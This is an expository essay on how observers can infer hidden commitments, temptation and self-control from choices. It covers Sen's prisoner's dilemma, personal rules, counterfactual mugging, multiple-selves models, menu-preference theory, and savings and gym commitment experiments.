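Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. Two players who act on these rankings both defect and get 2 each. Now suppose that both act as if they ranked mutual cooperation first, with the 3 and the 4 swapped. Each then cooperates if she expects the other to, and each gets 3 by her true ranking. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used this case against the idea that choices reveal preferences. An observer would conclude that each player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than take advantage of one, but their true rankings are the reverse. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), Sen connected the game to the rankings of rankings described earlier, since a moral code can recommend acting on a ranking that one doesn't have.

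These players' choices also depend on what they expect each other to do. Even with the 3 and the 4 swapped, a player who expects the other to defect gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Two people who are both willing to cooperate may therefore defect because neither trusts the other, and an observer would think they had never considered cooperating.

The game theorist Ken Binmore argues instead that a game's payoffs should include everything that motivates the players, including commitments of Sen's kind, so if two people cooperate, they were not playing a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen accepts that cooperation would show that the prisoner's dilemma had left out some of the players' motives or constraints, but he denies that anyone can infer the payoffs from how people play. The theory predicts only the equilibrium, so an observer never sees the choices that would have led to the other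 outcomes, and the players never get to choose among all four.

Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated, and what he would do if he knew that she had defected. Lehtinen objects that this changes the game, because in a prisoner's dilemma neither player knows what the other has done. And if we count choices that the players don't face, we should also count a choice between both cooperating and both defecting, in which they would pick cooperation.

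Binmore's question might still make a good experiment, and it would identify someone who cooperates only because she fears the other player will find out her plans. It wouldn't identify Sen's players. Someone who acts as if she ranked mutual cooperation first will cooperate when she learns that Eve has cooperated, just as she would if that were her real ranking. To distinguish the two cases, the observer has to find out how she ranks the outcomes when she isn't the one bringing them about. Suppose a clerk records her move wrongly and she gets 4. If she is glad of the money, though she would never have defected to get it, then the table describes her true ranking even though she cooperates. Binmore's payoffs are just as good for predicting whether she will cooperate.

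### A rule that one lapse could end

A woman who carries cigarettes in her coat but never lights one may have lost her taste for them, or she may want one every evening and refuse it because of what it would lead to. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained personal rules by arguing that a person who treats today's choice as a precedent is choosing for many days at once.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker immediate pleasure worth 6 and does later harm worth 8, and she has present bias with β equal to 0.5 and δ close enough to 1 to ignore. Taken alone, tonight's cigarette is worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, so she would smoke it. Tonight, she values a cigarette on any later evening at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1. If smoking tonight means that she will also smoke on the next three evenings, the whole series is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she doesn't smoke. The link between evenings doesn't have to be certain. If one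 lapse raises her chance of smoking on each of the next ten evenings by q, the expected loss from those evenings is 10q, so she keeps her rule against smoking whenever q is above 0.2.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, use memory to explain why one cigarette would make the next more likely. People recall their past motives and feelings badly, so they judge what they are like from what they did. The woman may later remember that she smoked but forget how awful the day had been. Suppose she thinks her will is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that on a bad evening a strong-willed person smokes one time in ten and a weak-willed person five times in ten. After one lapse, she should put the chance that her will is strong at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or one in six. She now has less reason to hold out, because she is less confident that she will hold out tomorrow.

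To tell whether a woman avoids cigarettes because of a rule or because she has lost her taste for them, an observer can look for an occasion she could treat as an exception, such as her sister's wedding. If she smokes there, she hasn't lost her taste for cigarettes, and a rule was probably holding her back before. If she refuses, the observer has learned little, because someone with a strict rule would refuse too.

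The model also implies that records of choices made under supervision can mislead an observer. According to *Willpower and personal rules*, people achieve less self-control after external constraints. This fits the explanation from memory, because the woman learns nothing about her will from a month in a clinic where nobody can smoke. Her perfect record there is therefore a poor guide to what she will do at home.

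Bénabou and Tirole argue that people may also adopt excessively rigid rules, which show up as miserliness, workaholism or anorexia. In the last section, resolve seemed to favour an agent's long-run preferences, even if it hid how strongly she felt tempted. A miser's resolve may not favour even his long-run preferences. He may refuse to buy a winter coat that would make him better off by any standard, including his own, because he fears what one extravagance would lead to. To someone who saw only his accounts, he would seem to value money more than anything it can buy.

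### Paying after a lost coin toss

The smoker's rule protects her future, but in 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case on the rationality forum LessWrong in which keeping to a policy brings the agent no later benefit. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks you for the $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* adds that your decision will change nothing else.

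The original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, compares this with a contract under which you would lose $1,000 to a third party if you refused to pay. Such a contract would be a binding commitment and would make paying cheaper than refusing. But you hear of the game only after the toss, so you have had no chance to sign one, and you will never meet Omega again.

The case for paying is that a person with the policy of paying gets, on average,

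½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

while a person with the policy of refusing gets nothing. The case against is that the coin has already landed. As *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* explains, the halves in the sum are the probabilities from before the toss. An agent who uses what she knows now gives tails a probability of 1, and paying is then worth −$100.

An agent who wants nothing but money may still give $100 to Omega, because a policy of paying would have won her a prize in a situation that didn't occur. Someone who sees only the payment will look for a reason to make it, and may conclude that she is generous, frightened, or too rich to care. The observer has to explain her policy, and the payment is only the part of it that he saw.

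The observer can distinguish the two explanations by varying the prize for heads. With a prize of X, the policy of paying is worth (X − 100)/2 on average, so an agent who cares only about money should pay if X is above $100 and refuse if it is below. A generous agent should pay either way. The agent can no longer win the prize when Omega asks for the payment, so if changing the prize changes what she does, she is probably not judging the payment by itself.

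People disagree about whether paying is rational. LessWrong reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that most people would say yes if Omega often asked them such questions, and Nesov's remark that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be taken to favour refusing. The observer doesn't have to decide who is right, but he does have to find out how the agent reasons, because someone who refuses may not want money any more than someone who pays.

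He also has to know which other situations the agent had in mind. In the discussion of *Counterfactual mugging*, one participant imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Two agents who care equally about money and both choose the best policy may therefore act differently when Omega asks, because one of them gave No-mega a higher probability than the other did.

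### Explaining any choice with enough selves

An observer who sees behaviour like the smoker's may decide that she is several agents, such as a planner at noon and a smoker at midnight, each with her own ranking. Economists who take this approach usually solve the game between these selves by backward induction. They work out what the last self would choose, then what the self before her would choose knowing that, and so on back to the first.

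Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, show how little this explains without further restrictions. They prove that for any choice function, which lists what the agent picks from every possible menu, some game produces exactly those choices. In this game, the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, each branch ends in one of the alternatives, and every decision point has its own strict ranking of the alternatives. If an alternative is missing from the menu, they cut off the branches that lead to it.

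For example, suppose a man picks tea over coffee, tea over juice, and coffee over juice. Offered all three, he picks juice, which he never picks from a pair. The ranking tea, coffee, juice explains his choices from the three pairs but not his choice from the full menu. Five selves explain all four choices:

| Self | What it can do | Its ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, who moves first | Pass the decision to B or C | Tea, juice, coffee |
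| B | Choose tea or coffee | Coffee, tea |
| C | Pass the decision to D or E | Coffee, juice, tea |
| D | Choose tea or juice | Juice, tea |
| E | Choose tea or coffee | Tea, coffee |

When all three drinks are available, B would choose coffee, D juice and E tea. C prefers juice to tea, so C would pass the decision to D. A can therefore get coffee through B or juice through C, and prefers juice. Without juice, D can only choose tea, and E would still choose tea. C then leads to tea and B still leads to coffee, so A chooses tea. The choices from the other two pairs are also correct.

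The general proof builds up from cases like this one. It starts with the ranking that explains as many of the choices as possible, and the menus on which that ranking fails are called exceptions. Bossert and Sprumont first construct a game for any choice function with one exception. If there are more, they pick two, M and N, and consider two altered versions of the choices, one in which the choice from M follows the ranking and one in which the choice from N does. Both versions have fewer exceptions than the original, so by induction some game produces each. They then add a new self who moves first and decides which of the two games to play. The games lead to the same result on every menu except M and N, and on those two the new self ranks the agent's actual choice higher.

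*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to agents who may find several options equally good. *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to agents who choose at random.

So if an observer can invent any number of selves, and choose their order and rankings after seeing the data, he can explain any choices, and a perfect fit is no evidence that he is right. As Nishimura (2014) summarises it, the theorem assumes that the observer sees only the outcomes, and not the structure of the game, the number of players or their preferences. It doesn't show that people have only one self, and an account with several selves can become testable again if the observer has independent grounds for fixing some of these unobserved features.

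Bossert and Sprumont mention two ways of doing so. In 2007 Xu and Zhou allowed each alternative to appear at the end of only one branch. In the example, tea ends three branches and coffee ends two, and the explanation needs those repetitions. If each drink ended only one branch, the drink chosen from all three would have to beat one of the others at some decision point, and would still beat it if those two were the only drinks on the menu. The man chooses juice from all three but not from either pair, so his choices would refute the account. In 2001 Ray and Zhou instead fixed the order of moves and who makes each one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that Ray and Zhou's test requires the observer to see what happens in every part of the game, which amounts to seeing plans that the agent never carried out.

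### Tests that fix who chooses and when

Echenique and Tserenjigmid need less. They assume that an earlier self chooses first and a later self second, that the observer knows which options were open to each, and that both selves keep the same rankings across occasions. Each self can rank the options in any way, and the observer sees only what the agent did.

Suppose a woman decides at noon which of two cafés to go to, and at one o'clock what to order. Both cafés serve soup and salad every day. On Monday only the corner café has cake, and on Tuesday only the station café does. Three possible records show how the test works, if on each occasion the self who is choosing strictly prefers its choice to the alternatives:

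| Monday | Tuesday | Could she be naïve? | Could she be sophisticated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup at the station café | Soup at the corner café | No | Yes |
| Soup at the corner café | Salad at the station café | Yes | No |
| Soup at the corner café | Salad at the corner café | No | No |

In the first record, she goes each day to the café without cake. A sophisticated woman might do this because she knows she would order cake if she saw it. A naïve woman expects to keep to her plan, so on Monday she must have preferred either the soup or the salad at the station café to everything at the corner café, and on Tuesday either the soup or the salad at the corner café to everything at the station café. Both plans were possible on both days, so these preferences contradict each other.

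In the second record, she goes each day to the café that has cake but doesn't eat it. A naïve woman might set out for cake each day and decide against it at the counter. A sophisticated woman would have foreseen what she would order. On Monday she ordered soup at the corner café even though it had cake, so she could count on ordering soup there on Tuesday, when it had none. By going to the station café for salad on Tuesday, she showed that she preferred that salad to the soup. But by the same reasoning, she could have counted on ordering the salad on Monday, and she went for the soup instead, which would show the opposite preference. In the third record, she chose soup over salad one day and salad over soup the next at the same counter, and no single ranking for her one o'clock self allows that.

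Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the first choice is different on every occasion, only conflicts like the one in the first record can count against the naïve model, and only conflicts like the one in the second can count against the sophisticated model. These conflicts can extend over any number of occasions. So an observer can sometimes use the test to tell a sophisticated agent from a naïve one without asking about her plans or waiting for her to pay someone to restrict her. In practice, two days of lunches would not be enough, because a woman who likes soup best and doesn't care which café she goes to could leave the first record by chance.

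Economists often have only one stretch of spending for each household, which makes testing much harder. Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test of sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounting for such data. It checks whether spending satisfies the equations that an optimal plan would satisfy at the margin. For an exponential discounter, satisfying these equations is equivalent to fitting the model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this is not true for a sophisticated consumer with present bias, because some spending passes the test that no such consumer would choose. If prices over three periods are 8, 2 and 1, every pattern of positive consumption passes. The test also always allows δ to equal 1, even for data that only a smaller δ could have produced. A household that passes may therefore have no present bias, and the values of β and δ that an economist recovers from its spending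 may not be able to produce its behaviour. Echenique and Tserenjigmid still credit the test with clear progress on a hard problem, and they have no exact test for a single observation to replace it.

### A checklist for the observer

An observer can explain any choice by supposing a hidden commitment, so he should have some evidence for the commitment besides the choice it is supposed to explain. That evidence could be a contract, or a correct prediction about a choice he hasn't yet seen. Three questions help to find such evidence.

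- **What did someone remove beforehand?** The observer should look for contracts, locked accounts, standing orders and friends holding bank cards, and find out when each arrangement ends. If the agent's behaviour changes as soon as the arrangement lapses, as the reluctant bus company's would, the arrangement was probably responsible.
- **What would follow a deviation?** The consequence may be a fine, a price war, a partner who stops cooperating or a smoker's loss of confidence in herself. The observer can look for an occasion on which deviating would have no such consequence, or vary something that matters only off the path, like Omega's prize.
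- **Who is watching?** A threat needs a rival who knows about it, and Omega's prize depends on a prediction. A guest who would take the last mango if she were alone may leave it when others are waiting. If the agent behaves the same way when nobody can see her, her audience is a poor explanation. The woman on the tram buys her ticket although no inspector ever boards, so she isn't afraid of a fine. But she does see herself pay, and she may be protecting her opinion of herself, much as the smoker does.

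## Offering the agent a choice of restrictions

An observer could offer to take away the packet of cigarettes that the ex-smoker carries in her coat. Her response would help show whether she has lost her taste for cigarettes or resists them every evening, which another month of watching her would not reveal. If she no longer wants to smoke, the offer is worth nothing to her, but if resisting is hard work, she might even pay him to take the packet.

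An agent who is offered a choice of restrictions is choosing between menus, because her answer determines which options she will have later. These choices can distinguish people whose later behaviour looks the same, but they are easy to misread, because people have many reasons for wanting more or fewer options.

### Keeping options open

*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) credits David Kreps with first using choices between menus, in 1979, to study people who like to keep their options open. Suppose a man books a restaurant in the morning without knowing whether he will be in the mood for fish or pasta, which are equally likely. The dish he is in the mood for will be worth 8 to him, and the other will be worth 2. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 5 to him on average. One that serves both is worth 8, because he can order whichever suits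 his mood.

Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides, writes the value of a menu A in this model as

U(A) = Σ μ(s) max u(x,s)

where μ(s) is the probability of mood s, u(x,s) is the value of dish x in that mood, and the maximum ranges over the dishes in A. If the man happens to eat fish that evening, an observer at the next table would conclude that he prefers fish. An observer who had seen him pay extra for the longer menu would know that he might equally have wanted pasta.

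Kreps's central condition, monotonicity, is that adding options never makes a menu worse. In his model, an extra option makes the menu better only if the person would sometimes choose it. Dean and McNeill tested this with 124 people who did sums for pay. One contract paid $0.20 for 20 sums and nothing extra for more. Another paid $0.40 for 50 sums and nothing for fewer, and a flexible contract offered both rewards. About 35 percent of participants strictly preferred flexibility, and only 6 percent preferred to restrict themselves. Those who valued the extra option were also more likely to use it. Among those who preferred the flexible contract to the 50-sum contract, 37 percent did only 20 sums when given the choice, compared with 9 percent of the others.

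### Paying to remove an option

The ex-smoker who pays someone to take her cigarettes violates monotonicity. To describe people like her, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, replaced monotonicity with a condition they call set betweenness. Under this condition, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. The idea is that an option the agent doesn't choose can tempt her but can't benefit her, and that only the most tempting option on the menu matters.

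They prove that an agent satisfies set betweenness, along with standard conditions on choice under risk, exactly when the value she places on a menu A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum ranges over the options in A. Here u is her commitment ranking, the value of an option when it is the only one on the menu, and v measures how tempting an option is. Once she has the menu, she chooses the option with the highest u + v. The amount by which the most tempting option's v exceeds that of her choice is the cost of self-control.

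Suppose a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. For her, u is 10 for a salad and 4 for a burger, and v is 0 for the salad and 3 for the burger. Faced with both, she compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 3 and eats the salad. She loses 3 from resisting the burger, so the menu with both dishes is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 10, and one that serves only burgers is worth 7 − 3 = 4. If v is instead 9 for the burger, she compares 10 with 13 and eats the burger. The menu with both is then worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as the burger alone.

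| The woman | Salad only | Both dishes | Burger only | What she eats if she has both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feels no temptation | 10 | 10 | 4 | Salad |
| Resists, with v = 3 for the burger | 10 | 7 | 4 | Salad |
| Yields, with v = 9 for the burger | 10 | 4 | 4 | Burger |
| Feels no temptation on half the days and always yields on the rest | 10 | 7 | 4 | Each dish half the time |

Lunchtime choices reveal only the sum of u and v. The woman who yields has a sum of 10 for the salad and 13 for the burger, so at lunch she behaves just like a woman who feels no temptation and values the burger at 13. But in the morning, the woman who yields would pay up to 6 for a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, while the woman who feels no temptation would pay up to 3 to avoid it.

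Menu choices also show how strong a temptation is, as long as the agent resists it. If the woman resists the burger, the menu with both dishes is worth 3 less than the salad-only menu, and that difference is the burger's pull. If she yields, the menu with both is worth 4 however strong the pull is, so the observer learns only that the pull is at least 6. To measure it, he has to pair the burger with a dish she would choose instead. Suppose a fish stew has a u of 20 and a v of 0. She would choose the stew over the burger, and the menu with those two dishes would be worth 20 − 9 = 11. The burger's pull is the difference between this and the 20 that the stew alone is worth, which is 9.

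Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the woman's preferences do not change between morning and lunch. Removing the burger therefore makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in models of present bias it helps her morning self at the expense of her lunchtime self. But the formula does not establish that she would endorse her commitment ranking on reflection, since someone who books salads in the morning out of vanity also has such a ranking. Dekel and colleagues interpret the ranking as her view of what she ought to do, but they note that this interpretation is not part of the formal model.

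### People who expect to resist

The second and fourth women in the table place the same value on each of the three menus, although one struggles every day and the other gives in on half the days. This match doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the table. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, cites a proof by Dekel and Lipman that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits an agent who never resists temptation, but whose temptations vary at random. To tell the two women apart, an observer also has to know what they expect to do, or actually do, with the larger menu. Everyday records rarely contain this information, because someone who wants a smaller menu and gets it never faces the larger one.

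Toussaert avoided the problem with an experiment on 120 people at New York University. Each participant wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining one. For the next 45 minutes, participants had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and type it in at five random moments, for $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

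Before the task, the participants ranked three menus. One removed access to the story, another guaranteed it at the lower pay, and the third let them decide during the task. With probability one half, a participant got to decide during the task regardless of the ranking. Otherwise, a lottery assigned a menu, with better odds for the menus the participant had ranked higher. Participants therefore had a reason to rank honestly, and many who wanted access to the story removed still had it.

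Participants could rank one menu above another without giving anything up, so Toussaert also asked how much money they would give up, or how much extra time they would spend on the task, to get a menu they had ranked higher. In the second column of figures in the table below, a preference counts as strict only if the participant would give up money or time for it.

| Ranking of the menus | What it suggests | Share by ranking | Share by willingness to pay |
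| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No story, then deciding, then story | Expects to resist at a cost | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story, then deciding and story tied | Expects to yield | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Deciding, then no story, then story | Wants flexibility | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| No story and deciding tied, then story | Feels no temptation | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| No story, then story, then deciding | Would feel guilty about giving in | 6.7% | 8.3% |

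If participants had ranked the menus at random, each of these rankings would have had a share of 7.7 percent. People who expected to resist were therefore far more common than chance would predict, and people who expected to yield were less common. In standard models of present bias, only people who expect to yield have a reason to pay for a restriction, since an agent who cares only about what she ends up consuming gains nothing by removing an option she won't take.

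The participants' expectations and behaviour support this interpretation. Toussaert paid them for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do, because paying them to predict their own behaviour would have given them a reason to change it. Of the 43 people whose rankings put them in the first row, only one guessed that such a person would read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 then had to decide during the task whether to read it, and one did. Among everyone else who had to decide, a quarter read it. If the 43 wanted the restriction because they sometimes give in, they must give in very rarely.

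Their willingness to pay also supports this interpretation. Those who said they were interested in the story would pay an average of $0.20 to remove access to it, compared with $0.07 for the others. People who were less sure of resisting would not pay more. There was also some evidence that resisting the story may impair performance. About 52 percent of participants without access to the story answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those who could still choose to read it. The gap stayed about as large after Toussaert adjusted for differences in their menu rankings, but it was only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to measure it well.

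An observer who saw only how the 27 people behaved at their screens would conclude that the story hardly mattered to them. The same mistake could lead a government to underestimate the benefit of a smoking ban, by counting the relapses that the ban prevents but not the relief of former smokers who would have resisted anyway. Still, Toussaert warns against assuming that such people are equally common elsewhere. The session lasted less than two hours, the laboratory offered no other distraction, and the drawback of reading the story was obvious. Over months of ordinary life, more people might expect to give in, and more might mispredict whether they will.

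### Locked savings accounts

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines in which savers could bind themselves for much longer. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank offered 710 of them an account that locked their money away. Each client chose a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw anything before reaching it except in an emergency. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the lock had no financial reward, and in Kreps's model nobody would have a reason to prefer it.

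Even so, 202 clients, or 28 percent, opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to the offer than in a control group. The average for assigned clients includes those who turned the offer down. The difference was 411 pesos, or about $8.

The survey had included hypothetical questions about money now or later. Ashraf and colleagues report that women who were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones were significantly more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. Greater impatience about immediate payments in a survey may come from temptation or present bias, but also from uncertainty about the future or careless answers. Only temptation and present bias would lead someone to want to lock up her money, so the link with the account supports those two explanations,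 though it doesn't show which is right. Nobody observed what the 202 clients would have done without the lock, so some may have expected to spend the money and others to save it with difficulty.

Features other than the lock may also have caused some of the increase. Clients named a goal, most often a celebration, and received a certificate with the goal written on it. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that labelling the money for a purpose may have helped people leave it alone. Most clients also bought a coin box that only the bank had the key to, although it was easy to break open.

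### Contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less

Take-up of contracts that remove options varies widely between studies. In the experiments Dean lists, between 4 and 93 percent of people accepted them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021), Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested whether accepting such a contract shows a wish for self-control at all.

Researchers offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so it appeals only to someone who wants the threat of losing $80. The conditional payment was chosen by 64 percent of members when it required 8 visits, 49 percent when it required 12, and 32 percent when it required 16. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits on average.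 Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that gym members know they lack self-control.

But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and at each threshold, people who accepted one were more likely to accept the other. A member might want to go more often, or conceivably less often, but she cannot need to commit both to going at least 12 times and to going fewer than 12 times. The contracts for fewer visits were also popular with members who did not expect to go rarely and so could not count on the money.

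Carrera and colleagues attribute much of this to noise in how people value unfamiliar offers. Suppose the conditional payment is really worth $70 to every member, so all of them would be better off with the certain $80. If half of them overestimate the conditional payment by $15 and half underestimate it by $15, the first half will value it at $85 and choose it. The errors cancel out on average, but an observer who counts acceptances will conclude that half of the members want to be bound. When few people really want to be bound, errors can add many more false acceptances than false refusals.

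Prices give a more reliable measure. Suppose a member receives a payment for each visit and expects to go 8 times. If the gym raises the payment by 10 cents, the increase is worth about 80 cents to someone who doesn't want to change how often she will go, since she collects it on 8 visits and the few extra visits it induces are barely worth making. If she would pay $1 for the increase, the other 20 cents show that she values getting herself to go more often. Errors in such valuations do average out over many people. Carrera and colleagues used this method and found that members did want to exercise more, and valued the change in their behaviour at an average of $1.78 per additional visit. But whether a particular member's valuations showed this desire had little to do with whether she took a contract.

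### Other reasons to want fewer options

An observer can detect noise by offering the opposite restriction or by repeating an offer. In an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, data-entry workers in India could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target. As Carrera and colleagues recount, the workers with signs of time inconsistency were more likely to choose it, but only after they had experience with such contracts, which suggests that their first choices were partly mistakes.

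Participants may also accept a restriction because they think the experimenter wants them to. This cannot explain why someone would promise both to exercise more and to exercise less, but a general readiness to accept new offers can. An observer could test for such motives by keeping the choices secret from the experimenter, or by charging for the restriction. In a study that Toussaert cites, 59 percent of participants chose to bind themselves when it was free, and almost none did when it cost $0.25. Participants who refuse to pay may still want the restriction, but value it at less than 25 cents. More than half of Toussaert's 43 resisters were willing to pay something.

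Sometimes an agent restricts herself to influence other people. The reluctant bus company promised its passengers compensation to keep a rival away, though it was not tempted to share the route. Carrera and colleagues mention two such motives in studies of savings: conflict within the household and a wish to keep money from friends and relatives who might ask for it. A locked account gives its owner an excuse to refuse them. An observer could offer her a choice between that account and a secret one that she can open at any time. If she prefers the secret account, she is probably more worried about her relatives than about her own spending.

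Someone may also want fewer options because she expects to regret turning some down or to have to defend doing so. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has to treat a patient before she knows which of two equally likely types the patient is. The table shows how well each treatment would turn out.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
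| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

A test result raises the probability of type 1 to 0.6 or lowers it to 0.4. With only the first two treatments available, she uses the established one after a high result and the standard one after a low result, and averages 6. With perfect hindsight she would have averaged 8. If the experimental treatment is also available, she uses it after a high result and averages 6.5, but with hindsight she could have averaged 10. The extra option improves her average by 0.5 but widens the gap that critics can point to from 2 to 3.5. If each unit of that gap reduces her payoff by K, she gets 6 − 2K without the experimental treatment and 6.5 − 3.5K with it, so she will exclude it whenever K is above one third.

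An observer who sees the doctor exclude a treatment might think that it tempts her. To test this, he can offer to add an option that would never be the best, such as a treatment worth 7 for type 1 and 4 for type 2. Nobody could blame her for passing it over, because something already on the menu would have been better in either case. In Cheung and Wang's model, a doctor who fears scrutiny therefore never minds such an addition, and may welcome it as a safe compromise. If she would pay to avoid it, she has another reason, and temptation is a plausible one. Her later choices don't reveal her fear of scrutiny, because for any given menu and test result she picks the same treatment whether or not she has that fear. They do reveal how much she knew when she chose, and the observer can combine this with her menu choices to work out K.

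A failure of set betweenness does not rule out temptation either. Dekel and colleagues imagine a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but may crave either something sweet or something salty. They value broccoli alone at 3, broccoli with chocolate cake at 1.5, broccoli with crisps at 1.5, and all three together at 0. One snack tempts her only if she has the matching craving, while having both on the menu tempts her whichever craving she has. Set betweenness would require the menu with all three foods to be worth 1.5, like the two menus it combines. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves list uncertain temptation and temptation that grows with the number of options among the cases they set aside. Guilt can also violate set betweenness. Someone who would rather have only a burger on the menu than order it when a salad is available ranks the menu with both dishes last, as the people in the last row of Toussaert's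 table did.

Dekel and colleagues therefore propose weaker conditions that cover many more kinds of temptation. They caution that no pattern of menu choices can prove an agent was tempted, because other motives can produce the same pattern. An observer has to rule out the likely alternatives, and few have done so. Carrera and colleagues count 33 studies of who takes up commitment contracts, of which only 17 mention rival explanations and only 8 discuss them in depth.

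### Why people who need a restriction may refuse it

The opposite error is to conclude that someone who refuses a restriction doesn't need it, when she may also want flexibility. The woman in the earlier example values the salad-only menu at 10 and the menu with both dishes at 7. If she trains hard before lunch one day in four, and on those days the burger is the better meal and worth 19 to her, the menu with both dishes is worth ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 19 = 10 on average. The salad-only menu is also worth 10, so she is indifferent between the two, and an observer may wrongly conclude that burgers don't tempt her.

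A more flexible restriction would reveal that they do. Suppose a restaurant offers to serve her only salad unless she has trained that morning. The offer is worth ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 19 = 12.25 to her, so she would pay up to 2.25 for it. A woman with the same training schedule who felt no temptation would pay nothing, because she would eat the right meal anyway. The test is harder when the observer doesn't know what might change her mind. Dekel and colleagues exclude uncertainty about what the agent thinks best, partly because it would cause severe identification problems.

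Naïve people refuse restrictions because they don't expect to need them. A woman who will yield to the burger but expects to eat the salad without effort values the three menus at 10, 10 and 4, as if she felt no temptation. The observer can expose her mistake by asking what she expects to eat and then watching what she eats. The gym members overestimated how often they would go. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their β was 0.55 on average but that they acted as if they believed it was 0.84, so they knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it.

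People can accept a restriction because they are overconfident, or refuse one because they know themselves well. When Carrera and colleagues told some gym members how often they had gone in the past, and that members of this gym tended to overestimate their visits, the members became more aware of their present bias but less likely to take contracts to go more. Perhaps they realised that they might fail and lose the $80. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that offering commitment helps people who fully foresee their lapses but may harm those who foresee them only in part.

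Other people may refuse a restriction to prove something to themselves. Dean mentions this self-signalling as a possible reason why demand for restrictions is often low. The ex-smoker might keep the cigarettes in her coat because every evening she leaves them there strengthens her belief in her own willpower. To test this, the observer could offer to remove the packet on some evenings without telling her which. She would still have the satisfaction of not reaching for it, but would face less danger if she did.

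### When the choice of menu is itself tempting

Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, raises a deeper objection to Gul and Pesendorfer's method, which assumes that the agent feels no temptation when she chooses the menu. The thought of a burger at lunch may already appeal to her in the morning and draw her to a restaurant that serves them. If so, the observer never sees how she would rank the menus without temptation. Noor gives the example of addiction treatment. Alcoholics often say they want to take disulfiram, a drug that helps them abstain, and then fail to take it.

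In Noor's own model, future temptations affect the agent now, but less strongly than immediate ones. In the lunch example, a menu's attraction in the morning is its cool-headed value plus r times the v of its most tempting dish, where r is below 1. For the woman who will yield to the burger, the menu with both dishes has a cool-headed value of 4, and the burger has a v of 9. If r is 0.8, the menu's attraction is 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 11.2, compared with 10 for the salad alone, so she chooses the restaurant with burgers and then eats one. An observer would take this for a settled preference, although she would have given up 6 to avoid that restaurant if the burger had not tempted her in the morning.

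With the weaker temptation of 3, the menu with both dishes has an attraction of 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.4, so the woman who would have resisted still books the salad. She accepts a restriction she could have managed without, while the person who needs it refuses. People with more self-control may therefore be more likely to choose restrictions. Toussaert cites field studies of food choices and gym attendance in which people who bound themselves tended to be already behaving as they wished, though other studies find a weak link in the opposite direction.

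Noor looks instead at choices whose consequences lie far ahead. He takes reversals like the one in Thaler's apple example to show that delay makes temptation easier to resist. The observer should therefore ask the agent to choose between the same two options at longer and longer delays, and treat the ranking her choices settle on as her view of what is best. If the woman chooses the burger for today but the salad for any day more than a week away, the salad is her considered choice. The observer does not need to find a moment without temptation, because the method allows that every one of these choices may involve some. In Noor's model, it recovers the same ranking that Gul and Pesendorfer's method would if such a moment existed.

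This method is weakest in assuming that delay removes only temptation. The agent may also know less about a distant choice, or the choice may require so little sacrifice now that she picks whatever sounds virtuous. If the woman consistently orders salads for next month, she may be expressing her values or may not have considered how hungry she will be. An observer can check by telling her more about the distant meal, for example by reminding her that she has a race that day. If her order changes, the delay had removed relevant facts as well as temptation.

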